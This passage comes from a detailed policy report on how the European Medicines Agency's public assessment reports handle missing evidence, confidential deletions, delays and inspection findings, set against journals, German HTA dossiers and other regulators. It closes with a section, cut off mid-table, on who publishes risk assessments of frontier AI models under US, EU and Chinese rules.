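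Davis also described a US randomised trial of nearly 900 adults, in which Sullivan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding the statement "We do not know whether drug x helps patients live longer". Participants who did not see it were more likely to think that a drug which shrank tumours or delayed their growth would also extend life. The trial measured understanding, not treatment decisions, but it addressed the omission that Davis and colleagues had found in the overviews.

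The agency would need more than one such sentence. "We do not know" suits a drug that nobody has tested for an effect on survival. For atezolizumab in previously treated patients, it would be more accurate to write that a trial had tested whether the drug prolonged survival and had not shown that it did. Patients should be able to tell these two cases apart, because the second is less encouraging.

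Davis and colleagues also recommend drug facts boxes, small tables with figures comparing benefits and harms in people who took the drug and people who did not. According to their paper, large randomised trials with nationally representative participants found that these boxes improved people's knowledge, understanding and decision-making. A box for atezolizumab in previously treated patients might look like this:

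| | Atezolizumab | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 8.6 months | 8.0 months |
| Patients whose tumours shrank | 13 in 100 | 13 in 100 |
| Median length of that response | 21.7 months | 7.4 months |
| Patients with severe side effects | 55 in 100 | No figure in the effects table |
| What the trial did not show | That patients live longer than on chemotherapy, or which patients will benefit | |

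The figure for severe side effects comes from a wider group of 524 patients with urothelial cancer. The effects table gives no equivalent figure for chemotherapy, although milder side effects were one of the majority's main reasons for approval. Facts boxes would therefore also require assessors to include figures for both treatments in the full report.

Telling patients about doubts could change what they choose. Prescrire describes research in which respondents considered a new drug that had not been shown to extend survival and, on average, preferred to wait 22 months for strong evidence that it did. But too many caveats could overwhelm readers, and Davis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may still need to work out how much information to include. ESMO, the European cancer specialists' society, similarly argues in *Director of Public Policy Comments on BMJ Study of Utility of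 Anticancer* that it is hard to be reliable, clear and exhaustive in one document that everyone can understand.

### The agency's response

The agency does not appear to have published a reply to Davis and colleagues, though it invited Davis to present the findings to its working parties of patients, consumers and health professionals in September 2023. Pharmafile's *EMA responds to criticism of its cancer drug approvals* reports a published response from the agency's head of oncology to an earlier study by Davis. He defended approving cancer drugs without clear evidence that they help patients live longer or better, which is a separate question from whether the agency tells patients that this evidence is missing.

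The main proposal since then is to add a "key information section" about a medicine's benefits and risks to the package leaflet. The agency consulted the public on this in 2025, according to *Effect of communicating structured benefit and harm information in European patient leaflets*, the registration of a randomised trial of the idea. The London School of Economics plans to recruit 2,100 UK adults and give each of them one of three leaflets for a new cancer drug: the standard version, one with a key information section in words, or one that also includes numbers. The registry lists the trial as not yet recruiting.

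Leaflets reach more patients than overviews because every pack contains one. But they are harder to change, because EU law allows companies to include information about benefits without requiring it. The agency would need neither new legislation nor a company's consent to add a question to its own overviews about what is not yet known, but it does not appear to have announced any such change.

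## Confidential deletions, delays and updates

Patients and doctors who want more than the overview can read the assessment report, but the agency removes commercially confidential information from it first. The report is also not yet available when the committee has only just recommended a medicine. For medicines the EU approved years ago, much of what regulators have learned since is in other documents, some of them unpublished.

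### What counts as confidential

EU law does not define commercially confidential information, so the agency uses a working definition agreed with the national regulators, whose network is called Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA). HMA/EMA included such a definition in recommendations from 2010. According to EMA's *European medicines regulators agree a common, Europe-wide approach*, the joint HMA/EMA guidance of 2012 was the first consistent method across Europe for identifying such information. HMA/EMA (2024) set out the current rules, which replaced the 2012 guidance after a public consultation.

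Under these rules, information is confidential if it is not already public and its release "may undermine the economic interest or competitive position" of its owner. Read literally, this definition is broad enough to cover a trial showing that a medicine causes more bleeding than its rival, because that result could hurt sales. But the regulators also state that clinical information, including their own assessment of it, is "not per se" confidential, and they allow exceptions only in substantiated cases.

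| Subject | Normally open | May be confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Ingredients of the finished medicine; structure of the active substance | Detailed data on how the company developed the formulation |
| Manufacture | General principles; whether the company has validated the process | Operating conditions, details of the synthesis, names of suppliers |
| Quality tests | General type of test, storage conditions, shelf life | Detailed methods, acceptance limits, amounts of impurities |
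| Animal studies and clinical trials | Results and the regulators' assessment | Specific elements, in exceptional cases |
| Use after approval | Most of the risk management plan | Sales and patient numbers by country; forecasts |
| Business arrangements | Outcomes of inspections; names of firms hired to run trials | Other contracts between companies; plans for new uses or formulations |

Suppose an assessor writes that a company purifies an antibody at a particular acidity and temperature. The agency could replace this with a general description of the purification, which would keep a useful detail from competitors trying to copy the medicine without depriving doctors of anything they need. Deciding what to delete about impurities is harder, because impurities can harm patients as well as reveal how a company makes its product.

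Withholding patient numbers is also hard to justify. In 2007 Prescrire asked the agency how much patients were using nine drugs with known safety problems. The agency first refused, calling the figures an industrial secret, but then supplied them for the seven drugs it had recommended. A count of side effects means little without such figures. Thirty reports of liver failure would be alarming among 10,000 patients but much less so among 3 million.

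The company proposes deletions and the regulator decides. HMA/EMA require the company to explain how release could "specifically and actually" harm it, so a general claim of commercial sensitivity should fail. The drug industry's European federation, EFPIA (2024), had asked the regulators to consider withholding the dossier's entire quality module, along with three summaries, because so much of their content is confidential. Under the final guidance, regulators still examine each document individually.

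EMA now discloses some information that companies wanted to keep confidential. In comments to EMA on an earlier set of deletion principles, one respondent argued that even the existence of a pending application was strictly confidential. The agency now publishes a monthly list of the medicines it is evaluating, with the active substance and therapeutic area of each.

No one appears to have measured how much the agency deletes from EPARs, and an outsider would struggle to. In Kieffer's 2012 procedure, staff accept all the agreed changes and remove all comments to produce a clean text. The front page of the report states that the agency has removed confidential information, but the procedure does not require staff to mark where they deleted a passage. A reader who finds no figure for an impurity cannot tell whether the company never supplied it, the assessors left it out or the agency deleted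 it. A short note at each deletion, such as "manufacturing detail removed", would let readers identify deletions without revealing the deleted information to competitors.

Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, people who request documents can argue that an overriding public interest justifies releasing confidential information. Article 13(3) does not provide for this argument for EPARs. HMA/EMA warn that vague appeals to transparency are not enough. Still, a confidential fact about safety might in principle be easier to obtain on request than to find in the public report.

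### From the opinion to the published report

The committee's monthly meeting usually ends on a Thursday. The next day EMA publishes a short summary of each favourable opinion on a new medicine, with the full recommended indication and the main benefits and risks. The EPAR follows about two weeks after the Commission's decision. For a refusal, the agency publishes questions and answers the day after the meeting and the assessment report two weeks after the decision. If a company withdraws its application, the agency allows itself three months to publish the last report the committee adopted.

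Those two weeks are only the last part of the wait. Under the agency's 2026 timetable, staff finalise the EPAR by day 277, which is 67 days after an opinion on day 210. If the Commission decides at about the same time, the full report appears two weeks later, roughly 81 days after the opinion.

Lecanemab took about twice as long. The committee adopted its favourable opinion on 14 November 2024, and the Commission authorised the medicine on 15 April 2025, 152 days later. Adding the agency's standard two weeks gives 166 days, or about five and a half months. Part of the delay came from the Commission's question about the restrictions on lecanemab's use.

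Deleting confidential information should not normally delay publication. Under Kieffer's procedure, the English text is final within about two months of the opinion, but translation of the public summary begins only after that.

Most patients lose little from the wait, since the company cannot sell the medicine under the new authorisation until the Commission decides. But the press can report the opinion as soon as the agency announces it, when the only official account is a short summary. Researchers who suspect a flaw in the committee's reasoning also can't check for it in time to raise it with the Commission or the member states.

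Prescrire had a similar problem in 2007. The committee had first opposed the use of erlotinib for pancreatic cancer, then reversed its opinion after consulting a group of cancer experts. In January, Prescrire asked who the additional experts were. The agency replied that it could not name them because the Commission had not yet approved the new use. Prescrire received the four names in May and their declarations of interests in June. Two of the four had declared links to Roche, which sold the drug. Prescrire found no provision in the transparency rules that justified withholding documents until the Commission's decision.

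### Prescrire's 81 requests

Prescrire writes for health professionals, who subscribe to it, and describes itself as having no ties to industry. It is not a neutral observer of the agency, since it campaigned for the transparency rules of 2004 and then checked whether the agency was obeying them. Between January 2005 and December 2008, it sent 81 requests for missing EPARs and updates, internal reports, documents by companies or national agencies, and other information.

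According to Prescrire, the agency took far too long in 2005 to publish new and revised EPARs, and many of the dates on them were unclear. In letters that March and June, the agency acknowledged shortcomings. It said it was reviewing every EPAR that needed updating and had tightened its quality controls. Publication became faster from 2006, but some EPARs were still late in 2009.

Prescrire credits its own requests with some of the improvement, but the agency's review had begun in the same period, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The bulletin doesn't report how many EPARs were late or how long the delays were. Prescrire requested documents because they were missing or their public versions lacked detail, so the 81 requests are not a representative sample. They show that the agency repeatedly missed its obligations, but not how often.

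The complaint about variations, the changes made after approval, was more serious for readers because it concerned the agency's normal practice. For many variations, the agency published only a short entry in a table, which Prescrire found "too sparse" to be of much use, so the bulletin asked for the committee's full reports. Most contained extra information about side effects, but the agency had sometimes blacked out important passages. In a report on visual problems with pregabalin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, it had removed four lines of the eye experts' conclusions.

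The EPAR for zoledronic acid mentioned four cases of bone death outside the jaw. The agency first refused to release anything further, citing commercial interests and intellectual property. When Prescrire argued that public health was at stake, the agency answered that the file was confidential and that the committee's report contained more or less the same information as the EPAR. If that was true, releasing the report was unlikely to harm the company.

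The best-known document from these requests is the Swedish agency's report on rimonabant, with 65 of its 68 pages blacked out. The EU had authorised the drug in 2006, and by 2008 evidence of depression and suicidal thoughts was accumulating. Prescrire asked for information the company had collected under its risk management plan, and for the Swedish assessments of it. It received the report only after several exchanges, and even the date was illegible.

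This report was a national agency's assessment, not an EPAR. The EMA held it in its files and released it on request, so it is evidence of how the EMA handled requests, not of how much it deletes from published reports. Prescrire's *European Medicines Agency* (2022) gives a different count of the deletions, "the equivalent of 61 of 68 pages", perhaps because some pages were only partly covered. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the EMA's own 2007 rules, under which clinical data were not confidential. The EMA again cited commercial interests and intellectual property, and according to Prescrire it would have preferred to send its own report based on the Swedish one.

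### Fewer refusals, longer waits

The agency changed its policy in late 2010, after the European Ombudsman upheld a complaint by Danish researchers about its refusal to release trial reports. From 2011 it gave Prescrire almost everything the bulletin asked for, about 40 documents or other pieces of information a year. It still refused some requests while a safety review was under way. When Prescrire asked for a safety report on the multiple sclerosis drug fingolimod, the agency cited a review that, by the bulletin's calculation, had begun 34 minutes before the deadline for a reply.

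No later study appears to have measured how punctually the agency publishes EPARs. In 2022, Prescrire did not repeat its complaint about late publication, which is weak evidence that lateness had become less of a problem. The later measurements are of how long the agency takes to release documents on request. Doshi and Jefferson (2016), in *Open data 5 years on*, analysed 12 of their own requests from 2011 to 2015, mostly for companies' trial reports. The agency had completed nine of them, which took a median of 43 weeks (range 17 to 186).

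The agency did better on content than on speed. It redacted 10 of the 11 sets of documents it released, but mainly to remove names and other identifying details, and the researchers judged eight of the 12 requests fully satisfied. They also pointed out that no other regulator routinely released such material. The agency's delays look less serious given that other regulators would have refused most of these requests.

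By 2022 Prescrire complained mainly about procedures the agency had introduced from 2015 onwards. The agency would not start on a request until it had closed the requester's previous one, it released even short documents in batches, and after 2019 it allowed only two documents per request. It also gave companies 10 working days to go to court before it released a document that concerned them.

In February 2019 the bulletin Prescrire asked for the German packaging of a medicine called Ravicti, and received the 11 pages 91 working days later. The agency counted only 16 of those days, leaving out 65 days in the queue and 10 days for legal action. In early 2022 Prescrire expected to receive one document of about 200 pages and six sets of packaging a year.

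The agency defends the 10-day delay by saying that companies have a right to ask a court to review a disclosure before it happens. This is reasonable for a company's own unpublished data, since a court cannot make a released document secret again. It is much less convincing for packaging that patients can read at home. Prescrire found that the agency applied the delay to both, and to reports its own committees had written.

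The Ombudsman examined the queue in 2019, after a journalist complained, and found no maladministration. It noted that applicants could choose which of their requests the agency handled first, that drug companies suffered most from the delays because they made the most requests, and that the journalist had received 63 responses in 15 months. Prescrire replied that companies and consultancies, which submit 70% of requests, cause the congestion, and that researchers and non-profit organisations suffer from it. Both can be true, because a queue that treats every applicant alike does more harm to a small bulletin with a publication deadline than to a company with a regulatory department.

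Prescrire called for a parliamentary inquiry and more resources for handling requests. Its accompanying editorial, *The EMA is withholding too much information* (2022), nevertheless described the publication of EPARs as "a major advance in transparency". Prescrire objected mostly to what the agency leaves unpublished, and most of its requests concerned decisions made after approval.

### What the agency publishes when an authorisation changes

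A medicine can go through dozens of variations. After each one that changes the product information, EMA adds an entry to a running table called "procedural steps taken and scientific information after authorisation". It publishes its reasoning only for some types of change.

| Change | Does the agency publish an assessment report? |
|---|---|
| New indication, approved or refused | Yes, with any divergent positions if approved |
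| New indication, application withdrawn | Yes, if the committee had adopted a report |
| Conditional authorisation becomes a full one | Yes |
| New strength, form or route of administration | Only if there are new animal or clinical data and the agency considers the change particularly important |
| New warning, side effect or dose | Only if the agency considers the change particularly important |
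| Regular review of safety data | Only if the review is of significant clinical relevance |
| Other change, refused or withdrawn | Usually not |

The last row includes cases where a company applies to remove a warning and the committee refuses. The authorisation stays the same and the agency usually does not update the EPAR, so a doctor may never learn that the company challenged the warning, or why the committee kept it.

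The agency has expanded what it publishes since Prescrire's first review. In 2023, it began publishing the main body of new and updated risk management plans for all medicines. It announces changes to contraindications and major changes in how patients use a medicine on the Friday after the committee's meeting, and its 2025 guide confirms that this includes significant changes in the number or frequency of doses. But some changes still get a report while others get a table entry, and the agency decides which changes are "of particular importance".

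Two cases from Prescrire suggest that this leaves out useful material. According to the bulletin, the agency extended the use of the antidepressant duloxetine to children with generalised anxiety disorder by changing the section on doses. The committee had a 38-page report on the change, but the agency didn't publish it. In 2017 the agency's safety committee published a few lines about deaths among patients taking selexipag, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. Its internal report ran to 79 pages and included the company's answers to the committee's questions.

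Prescrire obtained the selexipag report with only slight deletions, a striking improvement on the rimonabant report a decade earlier. This also weakens the case for leaving such reports unpublished. If the agency can release a report to one requester after removing a few details, it could put the same version on its website.

### Reconstructing the evidence

The first assessment report can be a poor guide to an older medicine. The 2017 report on atezolizumab, for example, predates the restriction on its use in urothelial cancer. To find out what regulators now know about a medicine and why they believe it, a reader has to work through several sources:

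1. Read the current product information for the approved uses, doses and warnings.
2. Go through the procedural steps table and mark every change that affects efficacy or safety.
3. Read the original assessment report and the separate report on each new indication, noting which trials are new and which have longer follow-up.
4. Look for safety reviews and signals, some of which the agency publishes on other pages.
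5. Request the unpublished report for each important change that has only a table entry.

The last step can take longer than all the others. Suppose a medicine has had four new indications and 60 other changes, ten of which concern important side effects. The reader will find five full assessment reports, counting the original, but will have to request the reports on the ten side-effect changes. At two reports per request, that means five requests, made one at a time. If each takes three or four months, as Prescrire found it can, the reader will need 15 to 20 months to get them all.

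The agency could shorten this work considerably by publishing its existing report whenever it changes a dose, a warning or the list of side effects for clinical reasons. Staff would have to check more documents for confidential information, but they already do this each time someone requests one. The agency could also keep a cumulative list of each medicine's trials, with a link to the report assessing each trial. Readers would then not have to search 60 table entries to find out whether a later trial had confirmed the first.

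## What EPARs reveal compared with journals, study reports and other regulators' reviews

Readers who find gaps in an EPAR can sometimes fill them without sending the agency a request and waiting, by looking for the same trial in a medical journal, a public registry, a German assessment of the medicine, the company's study report or another regulator's review. Researchers who compared several of these sources found that journals described trials more completely than EPARs did, but that EPARs sometimes contained serious doubts about a trial's data that the journals never printed.

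### German assessments, journals and registries

Since 2011, German law has required a company that launches a new drug to submit a standardised dossier of all the evidence on whether the drug is better than an appropriate alternative. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), Germany's HTA body, generally assesses the dossier and publishes its assessment online. The dossiers include data from unpublished clinical study reports, so outsiders can use the German documents to see much of what other sources leave out.

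*Information on new drugs at market entry* (Köhler, Haag and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison for 15 drugs and 22 trials that IQWiG had assessed between January 2011 and February 2013. It checked whether each source fully reported eight items about a trial's methods and eleven about its results. The results items were three descriptions of the patients at the start of the trial and eight outcomes that matter to patients. *Study Claims German Dossier Requirements Could Improve Open Access to Trial Data* (Mezher, 2015) gives the figures for each source, but only approximate ones for EPARs and registries.

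| Source | Methods items fully reported | Results items fully reported |
|---|---|---|
| German assessments and published parts of the dossiers | About 90% | About 90% |
| Journal articles | 67% | 41% |
| EPARs | About half | Less than a third |
| Trial registries | Less than half | About a fifth |
| Journals, EPARs and registries together | 75% | 52% |

Barbui and colleagues complained in 2011 that EPARs documented trial results poorly, and these figures support them. The journals did better even though their articles are far shorter. One likely reason is that a journal article usually covers one trial and many journals follow a common reporting standard, while an assessor has to summarise a whole dossier. Still, adding EPARs and registries to the journals raised the share of complete results from 41% to 52%, although the published figures do not show how much of this came from EPARs.

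The gap was much wider for patients covered by the approved use. Regulators often approve a drug for only some of the people in its trials, so the overall trial result can mislead. Suppose a drug helps 50% of 1,000 trial patients, but the EU approves it for only 400 of them. If it helped 35% of those 400 and 60% of the rest, a doctor who saw only the overall figure would expect too much. For approved subgroups, Köhler and colleagues found 71% of results items complete in the German documents and 11% in the other sources combined. For the outcomes that matter to patients, the figures were 70% and 5%.

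This weakness is not inevitable. In the lecanemab report, the committee put results for the approved group in the effects table.

The study has a small sample, and its researchers worked at IQWiG, so they were comparing their own institute's assessments with other organisations' documents. They also chose items that an HTA body needs, which favours documents written for that purpose. Most of the EPARs probably predate the templates that the EMA revised with the HTA bodies. But doctors also need to know how many patients died or had a serious side effect, specifically among the kinds of patients they will treat.

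### What the full study reports add

IQWiG researchers had already measured how much outsiders miss without the company's study reports. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) examined 101 trials, mostly in depression or diabetes, for which companies had given IQWiG the full report. The researchers identified 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients and checked whether each source gave enough figures for another team to reuse the result. This meant the size of the effect and its precision for an average score, and the number and percentage of patients affected in each group for an event such as a stroke.

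| Outcome | Complete in study reports | Complete in journals and registries combined |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,080 outcomes | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Adverse events of special interest for the disease | 84% | 27% |

Fifteen of the trials had no public report, but that explains only part of the difference. Among the 86 trials with a journal article or registry entry, the public sources gave complete information on only 45% of outcomes, compared with 87% in the study reports. Companies made more of the later trials public, but public reporting did not become much more complete.

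Wieseler and colleagues did not score EPARs, so we cannot tell from their study whether EPARs fill these gaps. They also included only trials whose sponsors agreed to share a full report. Companies had not provided one for about six in ten of the trials in IQWiG's assessments. The researchers could not tell whether a random sample would have given different results.

The extra detail can change how a trial's results should be interpreted. *Why clinical study reports really matter* (Köhler and Wieseler, 2018) describes a trial that compared two diabetes drugs, linagliptin and glimepiride. According to the article in The Lancet, fewer patients on linagliptin had hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). In the full report, IQWiG found that almost all the episodes had occurred in the first 12 weeks, when investigators were raising the dose of glimepiride to reach a low blood-sugar target.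 Patients on linagliptin took a fixed dose with no such target, so the difference might have come from how the investigators used the drugs. IQWiG concluded that the trial did not convincingly show an added benefit for linagliptin.

Readers could see this only if they knew when the episodes occurred, which a summary can easily leave out. But few doctors could routinely read the full study reports. In an earlier analysis of 78 reports, cited by Wieseler and colleagues, Doshi and Jefferson found a median of about 450 pages of text and main tables, plus 550 pages of listings. An EPAR that highlights the doubtful points can show specialists where to look in the full reports.

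### How far the EMA publishes study reports

The EMA has published companies' clinical reports alongside EPARs since October 2016, on a separate website that requires a free account. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, each package normally contains the company's overview and summary of the clinical evidence, a report on each study, the protocols, the statistical methods and a blank copy of the form investigators used to record patients' data. This policy covers applications submitted from 2015 onwards, whether or not they succeeded. The agency published 54 dossiers on 50 medicines in the first year.

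The agency later suspended this work for everything except COVID-19 medicines. It has resumed publication for medicines with a new active substance that received a committee opinion from September 2023 onwards or that the company withdrew before the opinion. This group includes lecanemab. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024), by the agency's head of this work, sets out a plan to include almost all new applications, major new uses and new forms of existing medicines from the second quarter of 2025. The policy would still exclude generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and hybrids, which rely partly on an existing medicine's data.

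This extension is probably in force, but accounts differ. Kirkegaard (2025), a consultant to drug companies, wrote that it had applied since April 2025. Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2* dates the launch to May. In August 2026 the EMA's page still described the extension as a plan.

The agency says it aims to publish study reports after the EPAR and within 60 days of the Commission's decision, or within 150 days of a withdrawal. The law firm Covington & Burling reported in November 2024 that the agency planned to give itself more time after approvals. Researchers still have to request reports from before 2015, and many of the most commonly prescribed medicines are older than that.

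The agency handles deletions better in these reports than in EPARs, because readers can see where something is missing and why. A black box with a red label marks each passage the company removed as commercially confidential, and a light blue box marks personal data. The agency also publishes the company's account of how it anonymised the data.

### Inspection findings that never reached the journals

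EPARs have a clearer advantage over journals when inspectors doubt a trial's data. The EMA can send inspectors to check whether investigators followed good clinical practice (GCP), the international standard for conducting trials and protecting participants. At least two inspectors from different countries usually visit after the trial has ended and the company has applied for approval. They can compare the company's data with the original records at the hospital, whereas journals' reviewers normally see only the manuscript.

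In *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, Terré, Becker and colleagues (2025) investigated whether journal readers learn what the inspectors found. They searched 285 EPARs, from July 2000 to April 2024, on medicines that the EU had refused or whose applications companies had withdrawn, and found inspections mentioned in 57. They then found 61 journal publications, including some conference abstracts, on 58 of the inspected trials.

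Only one of the 61 publications referred to the inspection findings, stating that a site had been excluded "due to quality issues". For 26 publications on 24 trials, the committee had concluded that the findings cast doubt on the data, but none of these publications mentioned the inspection. The researchers found no correction, retraction or expression of concern about the findings.

Some authors could not have known about the inspection findings when they published. The publication appeared before the EPAR in 47 cases. An early version of the study, *Concordance between EMA Good Clinical Practice inspections and medical literature*, reports that the inspection took place before publication in 20 cases and after it in 17, with no date available for the other 24. But journals can correct an article years later, so the timing does not explain why none did. The study has since passed peer review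 and appeared in BMC Medicine in December 2025, with the same main counts.

Four of the trials show how much the findings could matter.

| Medicine | Journal and year | What the EPAR reported | Consequence for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine for children | New England Journal of Medicine, 2011 | At one site, none of 152 vaccinated children had a flu-like illness, compared with 23.6% of children in the whole trial who did | Inspectors recommended rejecting the trial's results |
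| Abaloparatide for osteoporosis | JAMA, 2016 | Data from two Czech sites, with 16% of the patients, were unreliable | Without these sites, the drug had no significant effect on fractures outside the spine |
| Masitinib for systemic mastocytosis, a blood disease | The Lancet, 2017 | Blinding had failed, and adverse events were missing from the study report | The findings seriously called the trial's data into question |
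| Daprodustat for anaemia in kidney disease | New England Journal of Medicine, 2021 | The company suspected fraud at three sites with 88 patients | Removing these patients made no meaningful difference |

In the vaccine trial, the committee calculated that the chance of none of the 152 children at the site falling ill was about two in a billion billion. The calculation assumes that these children had the same risk as the others and fell ill independently. Flu spreads unevenly, so the true chance would be higher, but the figure gave the committee good reason to doubt that the site had recorded illnesses properly.

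The daprodustat case shows why an inspection finding should not automatically lead to a retraction. Terré and colleagues instead want journals to tell readers which parts of a trial remain reliable. This matters because other researchers rely on these articles. Other papers had cited the 26 doubtful publications a median of 135 times each, including five times in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials.

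The EPARs' accounts of inspections were far from complete. The EMA does not require assessors to mention inspections, although they usually do so if one affected the decision. In 26 of the 57 EPARs, the assessors did not say whether the inspectors had classed their findings as critical, major or minor. In 10, they gave too little detail for the researchers to judge whether the data were reliable. The researchers asked the agency for full inspection reports in December 2024 and had no answer by 12 September 2025.

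The study also covers only medicines that did not win approval, where serious findings are probably more common, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to approved medicines. Terré and colleagues recommend making the same comparison for approved medicines, which would be more useful to doctors.

### The American, Australian and Canadian reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes signed reviews by its medical, statistical and other specialists, so outsiders can compare their conclusions with those of the officials who made the decision. US law requires the summary of the reviews to note important disagreements within the team and with the company, and how they were resolved. It also forbids managers to alter a scientific review once it is final. In recent years the FDA has combined many of the separate reviews into one document, which is easier to follow but closer to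 the EMA's format.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) publishes an Australian Public Assessment Report, or AusPAR, and Health Canada publishes a Summary Basis of Decision. Like the EMA, both write a single account, but they differ in how much of the discussion they include.

| | EMA: EPAR | FDA: review documents | TGA: AusPAR | Health Canada: Summary Basis of Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
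| Authorship | Committee, with national assessors and EMA staff | Named reviewers and senior officials | TGA staff | Health Canada staff |
| Length | Often over 100 pages | Often hundreds of pages, sometimes in several files | Usually tens of pages | Usually the shortest |
| Visible disagreement | Dissent at the final vote | Differences between reviewers and their superiors | Often the official's concerns, the company's reply and outside experts' advice | Little |
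| Readability | Technical, with a plain-language overview | Technical, with separate short pages for the public | Technical | Question headings, but much technical language |

The FDA must post its reviews within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The EMA aims to publish its reports within two weeks of the Commission's decision, which comes after the EMA's own recommendation.

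The FDA also publishes briefing documents before its public advisory meetings, so outsiders can sometimes intervene before a decision. EPARs don't allow this because they come out after the decision. The Australian medicines organisation NPS gives the example of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that an FDA advisory committee considered in September 2005. Outside researchers analysed the published data and found more deaths and serious heart problems among patients who took it. The company later abandoned the drug.

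FDA reviews have also revealed many trials that journal readers could not have found. *Publication of Clinical Trials Supporting Successful New Drug Applications* (2008) identified 909 trials in the FDA's reviews of 90 drugs approved between 1998 and 2000. By August 2006, only 43% of all the trials and 76% of the pivotal ones had appeared in journals.

The regulators also work from different data. According to *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence*, a 2012 review, European regulators received mainly summary results based on the company's statistical analysis, while the FDA asked for data on each patient. Reviewers with patient-level data can rerun the analysis and publish the result, whereas assessors who have only the company's tables can question the method or request a new calculation but have less independent work to report. The EMA has since tested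 using patient-level data in its own assessments.

At 49 trial sites and companies that both agencies inspected between 2009 and 2015, EMA inspectors recorded 620 findings and FDA inspectors recorded 335, according to *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*. The higher count does not prove that the European inspections were more thorough, because the agencies may divide and classify problems differently. But the FDA publishes inspection reports directly and the EMA does not, so the count does suggest that EMA inspectors collect a great deal of information that the public never sees.

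### Which problems the EMA could solve itself

The EMA could publish much more complete results without new trials. Its assessors receive the companies' study reports, and IQWiG has shown that a public body can report most of the important outcomes from such material around the time a drug reaches the market. Results for the patients covered by the approval sometimes require an extra analysis, which German law requires the company to supply and the EMA's committee can request during the review.

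The EMA also chooses to keep its assessors' separate views and the full inspection reports out of the EPAR. The FDA's practice weakens the argument that regulators need this confidentiality to work properly, because FDA reviewers know that outsiders may read their disagreements and the agency still reaches decisions. The EMA could start by describing in full the inspection findings that affected an opinion.

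Other problems would remain whatever format the agency used. A report can't include a comparison that nobody has made, and a fuller report is harder for most people to read, so a regulator that publishes more also has to write a good summary. *Patients deserve better information on new drugs* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) calls on drug regulators in general, not only the EMA, to provide more useful and trustworthy information.

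EU and US regulators have also failed to get inspection findings into journals. In a 2015 study that Terré and colleagues cite, Charles Seife identified 78 articles on 57 trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, and 96% of the articles did not mention them. The FDA's greater openness had not solved the problem. Regulators could send each serious finding to the journal with the trial's registration number so that editors are less likely to miss it, but editors would still have to decide whether to correct the article.

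## Who writes public assessments of frontier AI models now

EPARs and the FDA's reviews exist because a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. In the United States and the EU, developers can release a frontier AI model without official approval, so there is usually no official decision for a public report to explain. Developers write most of the public material on their models' risks. Government institutes and independent researchers also publish reports on some models.

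### Whether a government has to approve a model

In the United States, the rules come from an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers may voluntarily let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed either without authority from Congress.

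In practice, officials have gone further. On 12 June, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. The restrictions ended on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it more widely only after the administration agreed in July.

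The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The centre is progressive and often criticises President Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute has a similar worry. Its *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without having to publish its reasons. In two cases, officials influenced whether the public could use a model, and they do not appear to have published an assessment explaining why. Two cases do not prove that every new model needs permission.

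The public cannot read the rules for the voluntary reviews either. The administration reportedly finished them in early August and kept them confidential. On 9 September, a broad group of organisations asked for their release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The group accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards and structure of the process published. The rules were still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Some members of Congress want to make reviews mandatory, but in December there was no consensus on what a federal law should contain (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

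In the EU, a provider can release a model without the European Commission's prior approval. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

China may be the exception. Since 2023, its rules have required security assessments and registration for public AI services that could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says this has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over AI products. The institute is arguing against similar reviews in Washington, so it has a reason to describe the Chinese system harshly. If it is right, China makes the kind of decision that an EPAR explains. But Chinese authorities publish lists of the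 registered services and their providers without an assessment of each service.

### The existing accounts side by side

Developers write system cards, which cover a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. They also write risk reports, in which they argue at greater length that a particular danger is acceptably low. EU model reports go to the regulator, and the public may get a summary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish some of their own test results. Independent groups such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, review some developers' claims. The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors.

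| Account | Who writes it | On whose evidence | Does it explain a decision? | Who deletes material? | When does it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPAR, for comparison | Regulator | The company's studies | Yes, the official approval | Regulator, after the company's proposals | About two weeks after the Commission's decision |
| System card or risk report | Developer | Mainly the developer's own tests | Often, but the decision is the developer's own | Developer | System cards usually at release; risk reports sometimes months later |
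| Public summary of an EU model report | Developer | The developer's tests and any outside evaluations | It may summarise the developer's reasons for release | Developer | No fixed date, and not for every model |
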